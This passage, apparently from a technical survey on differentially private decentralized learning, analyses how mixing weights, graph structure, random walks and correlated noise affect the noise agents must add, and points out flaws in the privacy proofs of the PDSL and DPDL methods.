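Agents often give some neighbours more weight than others when they combine gradients or models. These weights change the required noise only if an agent applies them before adding the noise. In that case, multiplying a clipped gradient by a weight w means one record can change the result by wΔ instead of Δ, so the noise scale must change by the same factor. Multiplying by w after adding the noise is post-processing, so the noise scale stays the same.

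For a single message, the noise level is the same whether an agent applies the weight before or after adding noise. A gradient with sensitivity Δ = 2 needs noise with standard deviation σ = 7.46 for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With w = 3, an agent that applies the weight first has a sensitivity of 6 and needs σ = 22.4. An agent that adds noise first then multiplies both the gradient and the noise by 3, so the noise in its message also has a standard deviation of 22.4. Mistakes arise when a privacy analysis applies the weight to only the gradient or only the noise.

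The order of weighting and adding noise matters when someone adds noise only once, to a weighted sum of several agents' gradients. If a trusted server combined three gradients with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and then added noise, one record could move the sum by at most 0.5Δ, so the largest weight would set the noise scale. In decentralized SGD, each agent has to add its noise before its gradient is combined with any other agent's.

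An observer who reads every message can undo the averaging, whatever the mixing weights. Bellet and colleagues write the messages of a whole run as a matrix, built from powers of W, multiplied by the noised gradients. That matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so it always has an inverse. The weights affect privacy only when an observer misses some of the messages, which the next section covers.

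The weights can also leak private information. Suppose an agent computes w from its raw gradient, sends a noised gradient to one neighbour, and sends w times the same noised gradient to another. An eavesdropper can divide the second message by the first to get w without any noise. Weights are safe if they are public or computed only from noised gradients and public data.

### Keeping one's own model un-noised

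In the basic algorithm, an agent averages its own noised intermediate model with the noised models it receives. It could instead send out a noised copy and use its exact model in its own average. This might improve accuracy, but Xie, Liu and Chai (2025) proved in *Enhancing Accuracy in Differentially Private Distributed Optimization Through Sensitivity Reduction* that averaging exact models never gives a lower sensitivity than averaging noised ones.

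They worked with Laplace noise, but the reason carries over to Gaussian noise. To find the sensitivity in one round, we hold the past messages fixed. If the agent averages only noised models, its model is then the same under D and D′, and only the new gradient can differ. If it keeps its exact model, a difference from earlier rounds survives there, multiplied by the agent's weight on itself, ω_ii. When each round adds a new difference of at most d, the total approaches

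d + ω_ii d + ω_ii² d + … = d / (1 − ω_ii).

Xie and colleagues do not give this formula, but it shows how a mixing weight can affect the noise scale. In the three-agent line from the first section, agents 1 and 3 give themselves weight 2/3, and agent 2 gives itself 1/3. If the agents kept their exact models, sensitivity would triple for agents 1 and 3 and grow by half for agent 2. *Local Differential Privacy for Distributed Stochastic Aggregative Optimization with Guaranteed Optimality* (2025) reports the same pattern for a different algorithm with Laplace noise. In that algorithm, an agent needs more initial noise when the total weight it gives its neighbours is smaller.

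With clipped gradients, the sensitivity can increase even more. The replacement bound of 2C/B requires every other record's gradient to be the same under D and D′. If the agent computes its gradients at an exact model that differs between the two, all B gradients can differ, and the average can change by up to 2C. Xie and colleagues also proved that computing gradients at noised models never gives a higher sensitivity than computing them at exact ones.

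### How PDSL chooses its weights

In PDSL, the cross-gradient method from the previous section, agent i receives gradients that already contain noise and then decides how much each one should count:

1. For each noised gradient ĝ_j, including its own, agent i takes a trial step from its current model.
2. It averages the trial models within different subsets of the neighbourhood and measures each average's accuracy on a shared validation set.
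3. It computes a Shapley value φ_j for each neighbour, which is the average gain in accuracy when that neighbour's trial model joins a subset. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's payoff among the members.
4. It subtracts the smallest Shapley value from all of them and divides by the range, so that the results run from 0 to 1. It then divides by their sum to get shares p_j that add up to 1.
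5. It gives ĝ_j the weight p_j/ω_ij and adds up the weighted gradients.

A neighbourhood of ten agents has 1,023 non-empty subsets, so Wang and colleagues estimate the Shapley values from random orderings of the neighbours instead of trying every subset.

Suppose an agent on a ring gives itself and both neighbours a mixing weight of 1/3, and the three Shapley values are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. Step 4 turns these values into 0, 0.5 and 1, then into shares of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Dividing by the mixing weight of 1/3 gives final weights of 0, 1 and 2. These add up to 3, so the combined gradient is three times a weighted average, which a smaller learning rate could offset. Its noise has standard deviation √(0 + 1 + 4) σ, or about 2.2σ, compared with 1.7σ if all three weights were 1.

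Computing and applying the weights is post-processing, so they should not change how much noise each neighbour adds, although they do affect how much reaches the model.

### Why the weights appear in PDSL's noise bound

The privacy theorem for PDSL nevertheless depends on the weights. It promises (ε, δ)-privacy in each round if, for every agent i,

σ ≥ 2C √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε × (1/ω_min + Σ_j 1/ω_ij) / (p_min √(Σ_j 1/ω_ij²)).

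Here ω_min is the smallest non-zero mixing weight in the network, and p_min is the smallest share that any neighbour receives in any round. The sums run over agent i's neighbourhood, including i itself. The part before the multiplication sign is the classical Gaussian rule for one message with sensitivity 2C. Wang and colleagues apply this rule at every ε, although its proof requires ε < 1. The rest appears because they treat the weighted sum as the released quantity.

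That choice lets the proof count the noise of the whole neighbourhood as protection for each record. The pooled noise would protect a record only if the observer saw just the sum. Agent i receives each cross-gradient in a separate message, so the noise in one neighbour's message does not hide a record in another's. If ten fully connected agents with fixed, equal weights relied on pooling, each would add only 1/√10, or 32%, of the noise that a single message needs, and the μ of each message would be about 3.2 times too high.

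Other steps raise the bound much more. The proof's sensitivity calculation for the weighted sum includes the change in one agent's gradient, plus a term 2C/ω_ij for every member of the neighbourhood because the weights may also change. These extra terms are unnecessary by post-processing, because agent i computes the same weights under D and D′ for any given set of noised messages.

The extra terms would be unnecessary even if one record could change every weight arbitrarily. The shares add up to 1 and each clipped gradient has length at most C, so the weighted sum without noise has length at most C/ω_min, and two such sums differ by at most 2C/ω_min. For ten equal weights, this argument gives a sensitivity of 20C, while the proof by Wang and colleagues gives 220C.

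The most serious problem is that subtracting the smallest Shapley value makes the smallest share, p_min, zero in every round. The formula then divides by zero, so no finite noise satisfies it. If all the Shapley values are equal, their range is zero and the shares are undefined.

The required noise depends on the share because the proof bounds the sensitivity using the largest possible weights and the noise using the smallest. But a neighbour with share zero contributes nothing to the sum, so its record needs no protection in that sum. Its original message still needs the usual noise, whatever share agent i later gives it.

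Adding a small constant to each normalized value would keep p_min above zero, but the required noise would then depend on an arbitrary constant. Agents also learn the shares only during training, and the shares depend on the noise the formula is supposed to set. The bound above comes from the April 2025 version. Wang and colleagues published PDSL that year at ICDCS, a conference on distributed computing, and no corrected bound seems to have appeared since.

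### The bound on a ring and on a fully connected graph

We can still ask what the theorem would require in the best case. Let each neighbourhood contain n agents, counting the agent itself, with mixing weights of 1/n. The smallest of n shares is at most 1/n, so set p_min = 1/n. Relative to the noise that one message needs, the bound becomes

(n + n²) / ((1/n) × n√n) = √n (n + 1).

This formula follows from the theorem, though Wang and colleagues do not work it out. For comparison, an observer of all messages sees n noised gradients from an agent per round, so the √k rule from the previous section gives √n. The last two rows use ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

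| | Ring | Ten agents, fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood size n | 3 | 10 |
| PDSL bound in its best case, relative to one message | 6.9 | 34.8 |
| Noise needed against an observer of all messages, relative to one message | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| PDSL bound in its best case, as σ | 67C | 337C |
| Noise needed with the exact Gaussian rule, as σ | 12.9C | 23.6C |

The best-case bound is n + 1 times larger than necessary for one round, even when both calculations use the classical rule. Replacing the proof's sensitivity with 2C/ω_min removes this excess. The resulting bound happens to equal the √n requirement, although it still relies on pooled noise and on shares that PDSL never produces.

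Extra noise does give more privacy. Under Gaussian composition, multiplying the noise by n + 1 would cover (n + 1)² rounds at the same total ε, which is 16 rounds on the ring and 121 on the fully connected graph. Wang and colleagues plot runs of 180 to 200 rounds, so even this much noise would not extend the per-round guarantee to the whole run without random sampling.

With unequal weights, the bound can increase the noise required of an agent because of a distant link that has no effect on what that agent's messages reveal. Suppose two agents somewhere in a large network give each other a weight of 0.01. Since ω_min is the minimum over the whole network, the bound would require an agent elsewhere with three equal weights to add 63 times the single-message noise instead of 6.9 times, again with p_min = 1/3.

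Wang and colleagues ran experiments at ε as low as 0.08, but they don't report σ, C or δ. At that ε, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and ten fully connected agents, the best-case bound gives a noise standard deviation of about 4,200C on every coordinate of a gradient whose length is at most C. The bound as written is infinite, so the noise in the experiments must have come from another calculation. We therefore can't tell what privacy guarantee held when the reported accuracies were measured.

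### An un-noised gradient in DPDL

DPDL (Yuan et al., 2026), which shares three of its four authors with PDSL, drops the Shapley values because they are complex to compute and need a validation set. Instead, it compares each noised gradient with the agent's own gradient.

Let ĝ be agent i's own clipped gradient, averaged over the batch but without noise. For each noised gradient g̈_j in the neighbourhood, again including its own, the agent computes the cosine similarity S_j between g̈_j and ĝ. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The agent turns S_j into a calibration parameter

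a_j = 1 / (1 + e^(S_j)),

which lies between 0.27 and 0.73, with larger values for less similar gradients. With N agents in the network, the agent's combined gradient is

Σ_j [ g̈_j / (N√ω_ij) + α ω_ij a_j ĝ ].

The second term pulls the result towards the agent's own gradient, more strongly when a neighbour's gradient points in a different direction. Yuan and colleagues set α to 1.5 on fully connected and bipartite graphs and to 2 on rings. The agent adds the combined gradient to its momentum, takes a step, and broadcasts both the momentum and the new model.

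The weight 1/(N√ω_ij) multiplies a gradient that already has noise added, so it does not change the required noise. The weight α ω_ij a_j multiplies the un-noised ĝ, and the agent broadcasts a result that contains this product. DPDL also computes a noised version of the agent's own gradient, but uses it only in the first term.

To see what this exposes, consider an observer of every link. The previous round's broadcasts give the old momentum, so the observer can subtract it and recover the combined gradient. The observer can also subtract the neighbours' noised gradients, having seen those messages. What remains is the agent's own gradient with weight 1/(N√ω_ii) + αa, where a is the weighted average of the calibration parameters. Only the agent's own noise hides it, and that noise has weight 1/(N√ω_ii). Compared with an ordinary noised gradient, μ is larger by a factor of

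κ = 1 + αaN√ω_ii.

This derivation treats the calibration parameters as fixed. If noise dominates the gradients, similarities are close to zero and a is about 0.5. With equal mixing weights, κ is then:

| Graph | 10 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, α = 1.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Ring, α = 2 | 6.8 | 18.3 |

On a ring, κ grows almost in proportion to the number of agents, N. DPDL divides the noised gradients by N but not the un-noised one, so a larger network has less noise for the same signal.

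### DPDL's bound for the whole run

The privacy theorem for DPDL improves on PDSL's in two respects. It covers all T rounds, using the moments accountant, and it counts the un-noised gradient in the sensitivity. Its σ is a noise multiplier, since each agent adds noise of scale σC to the sum of its clipped gradients. For a neighbourhood of n agents, Yuan and colleagues require

σ ≥ c₂ q √(T ln(1/δ)) / ε × [ 2/√ω_min + 15αN/8 + αω_max N (h + 1)²/(2h) ] / √(n/ω_max),

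where c₂ is a constant without a stated value. The first term in the brackets comes from the noised gradient, and the two terms with α come from the un-noised one. The appendix ends with a slightly different formula, which loses the factor N from the middle term and assumes more pooled noise. The formula in the theorem is the safer of the two.

As in PDSL, the proof pools the noise of the whole neighbourhood, but an eavesdropper can subtract the neighbours' messages along with their noise. The proof also covers only the combined gradient and the broadcasts derived from it, not the n − 1 cross-gradients that the agent computes on the same batch and releases to its neighbours.

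Another gap in the proof is that the calibration parameters depend on the noised gradients. Because these parameters multiply a raw gradient, the supposedly noise-free part of the combined gradient changes with the noise, but the Gaussian result used in the proof requires the two to be independent. PDSL's weights also depend on the noise, which is harmless there because they multiply only noised gradients.

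The quantity h has a related problem. It is 1 plus the largest ratio, over agents and rounds, between the length of an agent's gradient without noise and its length with noise. An agent would therefore need to know its future gradients and noise before choosing σ. The ratio also has no upper limit, because the noise could almost cancel the gradient. In practice, when a model has many parameters and the noise is much longer than the gradient, h is close to 1 and has little effect. The proof could be corrected by setting a limit for h in advance and including the small chance of exceeding it in δ.

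The sampling rate matters much more. Yuan and colleagues set

q = B / (N m_min),

where m_min is the number of records held by the agent with the fewest. This is the mistake, described earlier, of dividing by the whole network's data. The true rate is B/m, where m is the number of records the agent itself holds. Since the required noise is proportional to q, the bound is too low by a factor of N from this error alone.

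For example, if ten agents split the 60,000 MNIST training images evenly and use batches of 216, the true sampling rate is 216/6,000 = 0.036, while the theorem uses 0.0036. The proof's main lemma requires q to be below 1/32, or about 0.031, so it does not cover the true rate. With more agents, each one holds fewer images and the true rate rises.

The theorem also requires ε ≤ c₁q²T. Yuan and colleagues state that their settings satisfy this condition but don't give a value for c₁. At q = 0.0036 and T = 500, q²T is 0.0065, so their ε of 0.25 for MNIST satisfies the condition only if c₁ is at least 39, and the proof gives no reason to expect a constant that large.

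The errors partly offset each other, so the table compares the whole formula with the noise an agent needs. It assumes ten agents with equal mixing weights, the values of α above, h close to 1 and a = 0.5. The unit is the noise needed when an agent releases one noised gradient per round, with sensitivity 2C and the true sampling rate. The constant c₂ cancels.

| | Fully connected | Ring |
|---|---|---|
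| DPDL's theorem as stated | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| The same formula with q = B/m | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| Needed against an observer of all messages | 4.5 | 6.9 |

The last row is √(n − 1 + κ²), which combines the n − 1 cross-gradients with the agent's exposed gradient. As stated, the theorem gives about 1/24 of the noise needed on the fully connected graph and about 1/8 on the ring. With the correct sampling rate, the formula gives enough noise on the ring in this example, because the large terms for the un-noised gradient outweigh the pooling. On the fully connected graph, it still gives less than half of the noise needed.

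### What the reconstruction attacks tested

Yuan and colleagues also tested DPDL with gradient-inversion attacks. They scored the reconstructed images by their structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. On MNIST with ten agents on a ring, attacks on the momentum scored 0.20 without noise and 0.045 with it. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 0.085 and 0.027.

The noise clearly made these attacks less successful, but the attacks were weak to begin with and did not exploit the un-noised gradient. The attacker used the difference between an agent's momentum broadcasts in consecutive rounds. An eavesdropper could do better by subtracting the averaged momentum that the agent actually used, and then the neighbours' noised cross-gradients. The attacker in the experiments left those terms in, so their noise helped hide the images.

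### Replacing the un-noised gradient

DPDL can avoid most of these problems with a small change. Each agent already computes a noised version of its own gradient and could use it everywhere in place of ĝ, including in the cosine similarities. All the weights would then be post-processing, so α, h, N and the mixing weights would drop out of the noise formula. An observer of every link would see n noised gradients from each agent per round, so the noise would have to be √n times the single-release level, with q = B/m.

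This need not make the combined gradient noisier, because σ could be lower. At the same σ, the noise would increase, because the agent's own noise would enter with weight κ/(N√ω_ii) instead of 1/(N√ω_ii). In the ring example, the change would multiply the noise in the combined gradient by 4, but the required noise would fall by the same factor, from 6.9 to 1.7 times the single-release level. The two effects cancel exactly for any number of equal mixing weights, as long as the calibration parameters stay fixed. Leaving the agent's own gradient un-noised does not reduce the total noise once the agent adds enough to protect that gradient against an observer of every link. Any accuracy that DPDL gains from the un-noised gradient at a given σ therefore comes from weaker privacy.

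## When the graph lowers the noise an agent must add

Only an agent's own noise protects its records from an observer who reads every message, and the graph doesn't change how much noise the agent must add. If the observer misses some messages, other agents' noise can also help protect those records, and the agent may be able to add less of its own. How much less depends on how much of the other agents' noise the observer can work out from the messages it receives.

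### Borrowing a neighbour's noise

TOP-DP, the 2020 method whose noise decay came up earlier, was an early attempt to use this. In each round, an agent keeps weight α on its own model and gives weight 1 − α to the model of one neighbour. Guo and colleagues noted that the neighbour's model already contains noise. If that noise has standard deviation σ, it enters the agent's next message with standard deviation (1 − α)σ. The variances of independent noises add up, so to reach σ in total the agent only has to add

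σ √(1 − (1 − α)²) = σ √(2α − α²).

At α = 0.25 this is 0.66σ.

An agent can add less noise only if the recipient doesn't know the borrowed noise. The agent therefore borrows from a neighbour with no direct link to the recipient, and it may send different messages to different neighbours. In a fully connected graph, no such neighbour exists. For that case, TOP-DP has a second version in which agents exchange models in pairs, and the same two agents can't pair up twice in a row.

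Guo and colleagues also assume that agents don't collude. If the recipient and the lender collude, they can subtract the lender's model from the message. Only the agent's own noise of 0.66σ then protects its gradient, so μ is 1.5 times the intended value.

Even without collusion, the recipient may know part of the borrowed noise from earlier rounds. Suppose agents exchange models in pairs, everyone knows who paired with whom, and α = 0.25:

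1. Agents 2 and 3 exchange models, and agent 3 mixes agent 2's model into its own. Agent 1 pairs with someone else.
2. Agent 3 sends its new model to agent 1, which mixes it in. Agent 2 sits out.
3. Agent 1 sends its model to agent 2.

These pairings obey the rule, but agent 2 knows both models that agent 3 combined in the first round. Agent 2 is missing only the fresh gradient and the fresh noise of 0.66σ in agent 3's new model. If the run starts with these rounds, agent 1's latest gradient is still hidden from agent 2 by noise of 0.87σ instead of σ. At α = 0.05, this noise is only 0.43σ.

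The TOP-DP proof establishes only that the lender and the recipient have no direct link, so it does not address this problem. In experiments on MNIST with 30 agents, the method's accuracy advantage was largest at small α, where the noise can also fall furthest below the required level.

### Averaging the same noise many times

Cyffers and colleagues designed Muffliato, an algorithm for averaging private values. Each agent adds noise to its value once, and then all agents average with their neighbours T times. To train a model, the agents repeat this procedure after every gradient step. Distant agents receive an agent's value only in averages that also contain many other agents' noise, so the privacy loss should fall with distance.

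Let [Wᵗ]_wu be the weight of agent u's noised value in the message that agent w sends after t averaging steps. Cyffers and colleagues bound the privacy loss from agent u to agent v, at Rényi order a, by

f(u, v) = aΔ²/(2σ²) × Σ_w Σ_t [Wᵗ]²_wu / Σ_j [Wᵗ]²_wj,

where w runs over v's neighbours and t from 0 to T − 1. The factor in front is the loss from sending the noised value directly. The fraction is the share of the message's noise variance that comes from u. It is zero until u's value has had time to reach w, and usually small afterwards if u is far away.

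The spectral gap sets the number of averaging steps. Muffliato uses an accelerated form of averaging that needs about ln(n)/√gap steps for n agents when their values differ by less than the noise. That is 7 steps on a ring of 10 and about 127 on a ring of 100. The observer receives another message from each neighbour at every step, so a small gap harms privacy as well as speed. Cyffers and colleagues show that, at a fixed average privacy loss, the error is within a factor of about d/√gap of what a trusted server could achieve, where d is the largest number of neighbours. This factor stays small on well-connected graphs, but on a ring it grows so fast with n that the advantage over local differential privacy disappears.

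A ring with mixing weights of 1/3 shows a more basic problem with the formula. The agents are numbered around the ring, and agent 0 is curious. Its neighbour, agent 1, first sends its noised value y₁. After one averaging step, agent 1 sends (y₀ + y₁ + y₂)/3. Agent 0 knows y₀ and y₁, so it can solve for y₂ exactly, which gives it the same information as if agent 2 had sent y₂ directly. The next message gives it y₃ in the same way, and so on around the ring.

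The table shows the loss on a ring of ten agents, as a fraction of the loss from a direct release, when agent 0 has just enough messages to solve for each value.

| Distance from agent 0 | Messages from each neighbour | Loss by the formula | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.053 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.002 | 1 |

The formula adds up the losses as if each message had independent noise, but all the messages contain the same ten noise values, so the observer can subtract one message from another to remove noise. El Mrini and colleagues use the same kind of algebra to attack noiseless averaging. Acceleration doesn't help, because agent 0 can convert the accelerated messages back into ordinary ones.

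Muffliato needs at least 7 averaging steps per gradient on this ring. After 5 steps, agent 0 can already determine every other agent's noised value, so distance on the ring gives no protection.

The formula's average over agents is still a valid bound. Under the exact calculation, the total loss from each message, summed over all the agents it could expose, is at most the loss from one direct release. If an agent receives 110 messages in a network of 2,048, the average loss to that agent is at most about 5% of the local figure. The formula can be wrong about how the total loss is divided between near and distant agents.

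### Fresh noise in every round

Mixing protects distant agents better if everyone adds fresh noise between averaging steps, as in the basic algorithm from the first section. On the same ring, agent 1's second message then also contains a new gradient and new noise. After agent 0 subtracts what it knows, agent 2's first gradient remains with weight 1/3. It is hidden by a third of agent 2's noise and all of agent 1's new noise. This gives

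μ = (1/3) / √(1 + 1/9) × Δ/σ = 0.32 Δ/σ.

The following message raises this only to 0.33.

A record usually affects many gradients, and these effects build up. The next table applies Koskela and Kulkarni's exact formula to everything agent 0 receives in a long run on a ring of ten agents. The two middle columns give the average μ² per round as a fraction of its value under local differential privacy. One is for a changed record that shifts the gradient by the same vector every round, and the other is for a shift that changes sign every round.

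| Distance | Constant shift | Alternating shift | Noise needed for the worse of the two, relative to local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.13 | below 0.001 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.11 | below 0.001 | 0.33 |

Other patterns of change may be somewhat worse than these two. For either pattern, the nine other agents' losses add up to 2, the number of messages agent 0 receives per round.

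Koskela and Kulkarni consider a weaker observer, an outsider who reads only one agent's state. They give a condition on the graph under which μ² grows each round by only about 1/n of the local value, the same rate as with a trusted server that adds up everyone's noise. In their tests on random graphs of 50 agents, every sampled pair met the condition once the graphs were well connected. On a large ring, the condition fails for any agent closer to the observed one than about 16.6% of the ring's length, which means every agent within 16 steps on a ring of 100.

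These results are seriously limited for training because they assume that each agent's contribution depends only on its data and on what the observer has seen. In decentralized SGD, an agent computes its gradient at its own model, which a distant observer hasn't seen. A changed record at agent 2 alters agent 3's model and therefore agent 3's next gradient. Under local differential privacy, we can ignore this by holding all messages fixed, but here the observer doesn't see most messages. Koskela and Kulkarni state that their formal guarantee doesn't cover such training, so the table shows how mixing can lower the required noise for fixed contributions, but it doesn't give a proven noise level for SGD.

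The 2022 accounting overstates privacy loss when training uses one averaging step per gradient. Bellet and colleagues compared it with matrix-based accounting (covered in the next section) on several graphs, including one of Facebook friendships. Matrix-based accounting gave privacy losses up to 10 times lower at distances of 1 and 2, and at least 100 times lower at distances of 3 or more.

### One model that travels

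In *Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks*, a single model travels from agent to agent, which avoids most of the repeated messages. The agent holding the model takes one noisy gradient step and passes the updated model to a randomly chosen neighbour.

Suppose agent u updates the model and agent v receives it i steps later. By then, i agents have added noise, and v hasn't seen the versions in between. If no gradient step can push two models further apart, the squared effect of u's update relative to the noise is at most 1/i of its initial value. That condition holds for smooth convex losses with a small enough learning rate, but generally not for neural networks.

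The matrix W now contains the probabilities of passing the model along each edge. If z is the noise multiplier, averaging over possible walks bounds the loss from one update by

(a/z²) × Σ_i [Wⁱ]_uv / i,

provided that z² is at least 2a(a − 1). The whole-run bound adds this up over all of u's updates, of which there are about T/n in T steps.

The sum is a form of *communicability*, a measure from network science that counts the routes between two nodes and gives long routes less weight. Two agents connected by many short routes therefore have a larger bound. In a fully connected graph, every entry of Wⁱ is 1/n and the sum is about ln(T)/n. In other graphs, a correction for each pair raises or lowers this baseline.

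In simulations with 2,048 agents, the random walk had lower privacy losses than Muffliato between nearby agents and higher ones between distant agents. On well-connected graphs, its losses were lower at every distance. The paper also compares accuracy on a house-price classification task, with the noise set to give both methods the same average privacy loss. At an average loss of 1, accuracy on a fully connected graph was 90% for the random walk and 70% for Muffliato. On a grid, it was 85% and 73%. Part of this difference arises because the random walk makes many small updates, while Muffliato makes a few large ones.

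The bound assumes that an agent doesn't know which agent sent it the model, which requires anonymous routing. Without anonymity, the paper uses the largest privacy loss to any of the recipient's neighbours, including the updating agent itself if the two are linked. Linked agents then lose much of the benefit.

### Counting only the first arrival

Once agent v has seen u's update, later visits by the model reveal nothing more about it, because v could simulate the rest of the walk. The communicability sum counts those visits too, so Li and colleagues replace [Wⁱ]_uv with the probability that the model reaches v for the first time after i steps.

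In a fully connected graph of 256 agents, where an agent keeps the model with probability 1/256, the original sum over 10,000 steps is 0.038. Using first arrivals instead gives ln(256)/255 ≈ 0.022. The original sum keeps growing with the length of the run, while the sum with first arrivals levels off.

Li and colleagues' second improvement is to use f-differential privacy, which tracks the whole trade-off curve between an observer's false alarms and misses. Gaussian differential privacy is the special case where this curve belongs to a single Gaussian release. The model's arrival time is random, so the privacy loss is a mixture of many cases. They combine the curves for these cases directly, which loses less information than combining their Rényi bounds.

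On a hypercube of 32 agents, the new method gave a lower ε for nearly every pair at δ = 10⁻⁵. It also beat a version of the Rényi bound that used first arrivals, so both changes help. Li and colleagues then trained an MNIST classifier with 256 agents, each holding 64 images. The table shows test accuracy in percent when each method sets the noise for the same ε.

| Graph | ε | Original Rényi bound | Rényi with first arrivals | f-differential privacy |
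|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Fully connected | 5 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 86.9 |
| Expander | 10 | 79.7 | 82.3 | 85.4 |
| Expander | 5 | 64.7 | 70.6 | 79.2 |

An expander is a sparse graph on which information still spreads quickly. On expanders, the gains are largest at ε = 5, where the looser bounds require the most extra noise.

The noise in these experiments protects agent 1's data from agent 2. Another pair could have a higher ε at the same noise level. The classifier was also a small convolutional network, so its training loss is not convex. Li and colleagues provide a separate bound for such models, but it doesn't count any reduction in privacy loss from noise added at later steps. Under that bound, distance between agents in the graph improves privacy only if the model may never reach the observer.

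The number of updates adds uncertainty too, because a random walk may visit some agents unusually often. Li and colleagues allow for (1 + ζ)T/n visits and bound the probability of exceeding this by

exp(−(1 − λ₂)/(1 + λ₂) × 2ζ²T/n²),

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of W. With 256 agents, 10,000 steps and λ₂ = 0, keeping this probability below 10⁻⁵ requires ζ of about 6.1. The accounting must then cover about 280 visits, although the average is 39. The random-walk paper has a simple solution, which is to set a maximum number of updates per agent. An agent that reaches the limit still adds noise to the model but stops using its data.

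### Real social graphs

Most of these tests used synthetic graphs, whose links are more regular than those between real organizations. Damie and Cyffers (2025), in *Fedivertex*, collected 182 graphs from seven decentralized social networks, including Mastodon and PeerTube, covering 13 types of graph in 14 weekly snapshots. Each node is a server that hosts many users, so it could plausibly take part in decentralized training.

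They repeated the random-walk experiments and found that privacy loss between servers closely followed communicability, for example on the graph of Bookwyrm, a network for book reviews. This is expected because the bound they computed is itself a communicability formula. The experiments show that the formula gives very different losses for different pairs of servers on real graphs, but they don't measure what an attacker could learn.

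In the accuracy test, training converged more slowly on a Mastodon graph with 3,852 servers than on a synthetic graph of the same size. Damie and Cyffers suggest that this may be because the walk rarely reaches servers with a single link. Those servers contribute little to the model, and reaching the same accuracy would require longer training, which adds to the privacy loss.

### The nearest neighbour sets the noise

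One objection to all these methods is that an agent must also protect its records from its neighbours. When agents average, a neighbour can learn almost as much as an eavesdropper, as the earlier hub example showed. On the ring of ten, fresh noise from other agents reduces the noise needed against a neighbour by only about 4%, even in a long run. An agent uses the same noise for everyone, so it can reduce its noise by only that 4% if it needs the same guarantee against every other agent. It can use the much lower noise levels for distant agents only if it accepts a weaker guarantee against its neighbours.

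This may be reasonable when the links reflect trust. Cyffers and colleagues give the example of a patient who trusts a family doctor more than other doctors, and other doctors more than the staff of a regional agency. But if the graph was chosen for speed, an agent may have no such reason to trust its neighbours.

Average privacy losses can understate the loss to a neighbour. On the ring of ten, the average μ² is 2/9 of the local value. If the agents used this average to set their noise for a whole-run guarantee of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, they would add 47% of the noise that local differential privacy requires. For the alternating shift, μ against a neighbour would then be about twice the target, and the true ε would be 2.2. Cyffers and colleagues acknowledge that the average is not a proper privacy guarantee, and the random-walk paper warns that different budgets for different pairs can create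 "a false sense of security". Both papers still use average losses to compare methods.

Redrawing the graph at random during training addresses the objection more directly and also helps against colluders. When Cyffers and colleagues drew a new random graph after each gradient step, with 2,000 or 4,000 agents, the computed privacy loss to every other agent was clearly below the local figure. Over many rounds, each pair's loss moves towards the average, so the average becomes a better guide to an agent's risk. However, agents must be able to connect to almost any other agent, which rules out settings where geography or existing relationships fix the links.

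## Correlated noise: adding noise that later cancels

Independent noise hides each agent's message, but it builds up in the shared model. If ten agents each add the 3.73Δ of noise needed for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the average of their gradients has noise of 1.18Δ. A trusted server could protect the same average with noise of only 0.37Δ, because one record changes the average by only Δ/10. Agents can close most of this gap by coordinating their noise so that it is large in every message but nearly cancels in the average.

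### Two agents with a shared seed

Suppose agents 1 and 2 exchange a secret random seed and use it to generate the same Gaussian vector v. Agent 1 sends g₁ + v and agent 2 sends g₂ − v. The average of the two messages is exactly (g₁ + g₂)/2.

If v were the only noise, an outsider who read both messages could add them and get g₁ + g₂ exactly. Each agent therefore also adds a smaller independent noise term, u₁ or u₂, that doesn't cancel. The table uses a standard deviation of 10Δ for v and 2.68Δ for each of u₁ and u₂, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and a single round.

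| Observer | What it can use | ε for agent 1's record |
|---|---|---|
| Third agent linked only to agent 1 | g₁ + v + u₁ | 0.33 |
| Third agent linked to both, or an outsider reading both messages | g₁ + v + u₁ and g₂ − v + u₂ | 1.0 |
| Agent 2, which knows v | g₁ + u₁ | 1.4 |

The average now has noise of 1.90Δ. Independent noise with the same guarantee against the outsider would leave 2.64Δ in the average, and a trusted server would need to add 1.87Δ.

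Vithana, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation*, explain the gain with a similar two-user example. An outsider may already know agent 2's data, and can then work out agent 2's total noise. Only the part of agent 1's noise that the outsider cannot predict from agent 2's noise protects agent 1. If privacy requires that part to have variance γ², and the two noises have correlation ρ, the noise in their sum has variance

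2γ² / (1 − ρ).

This is 2γ² for independent noise and 4γ² at ρ = 0.5. It falls towards γ², the trusted server's level, as ρ approaches −1, but the noise in each message then has to grow without limit.

Agent 2 learns more than the outsider because it knows v and not only the total u₂ − v. With two agents, the shared noise doesn't protect agent 1 from agent 2, so agent 1 would still need independent noise of 3.73Δ for ε = 1. In a larger network, an agent can share noise with several others, and a curious neighbour knows only some of it.

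### DECOR

DECOR, the 2024 method of Allouah and colleagues, applies this idea to every link of the graph. Neighbours exchange seeds in one encrypted round before training. In each training round, agent i replaces its clipped gradient with

g_i + Σ_j v_ij + u_i, where v_ij = −v_ji.

The sum runs over its neighbours. Each v_ij has standard deviation σ_cor, and the independent part u_i has standard deviation σ_ind. The agents then take their local steps and average as usual.

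To find the privacy loss, we need the covariance of all the agents' noise, which is

Σ = σ_ind² I + σ_cor² L.

L is the graph's Laplacian matrix. It has each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. For an outsider who reads every message, one round has μ² = Δ² times the largest diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹. Allouah and colleagues bound this by

μ² ≤ Δ² [ 1/(nσ_ind²) + (1 − 1/n)/(σ_ind² + aσ_cor²) ].

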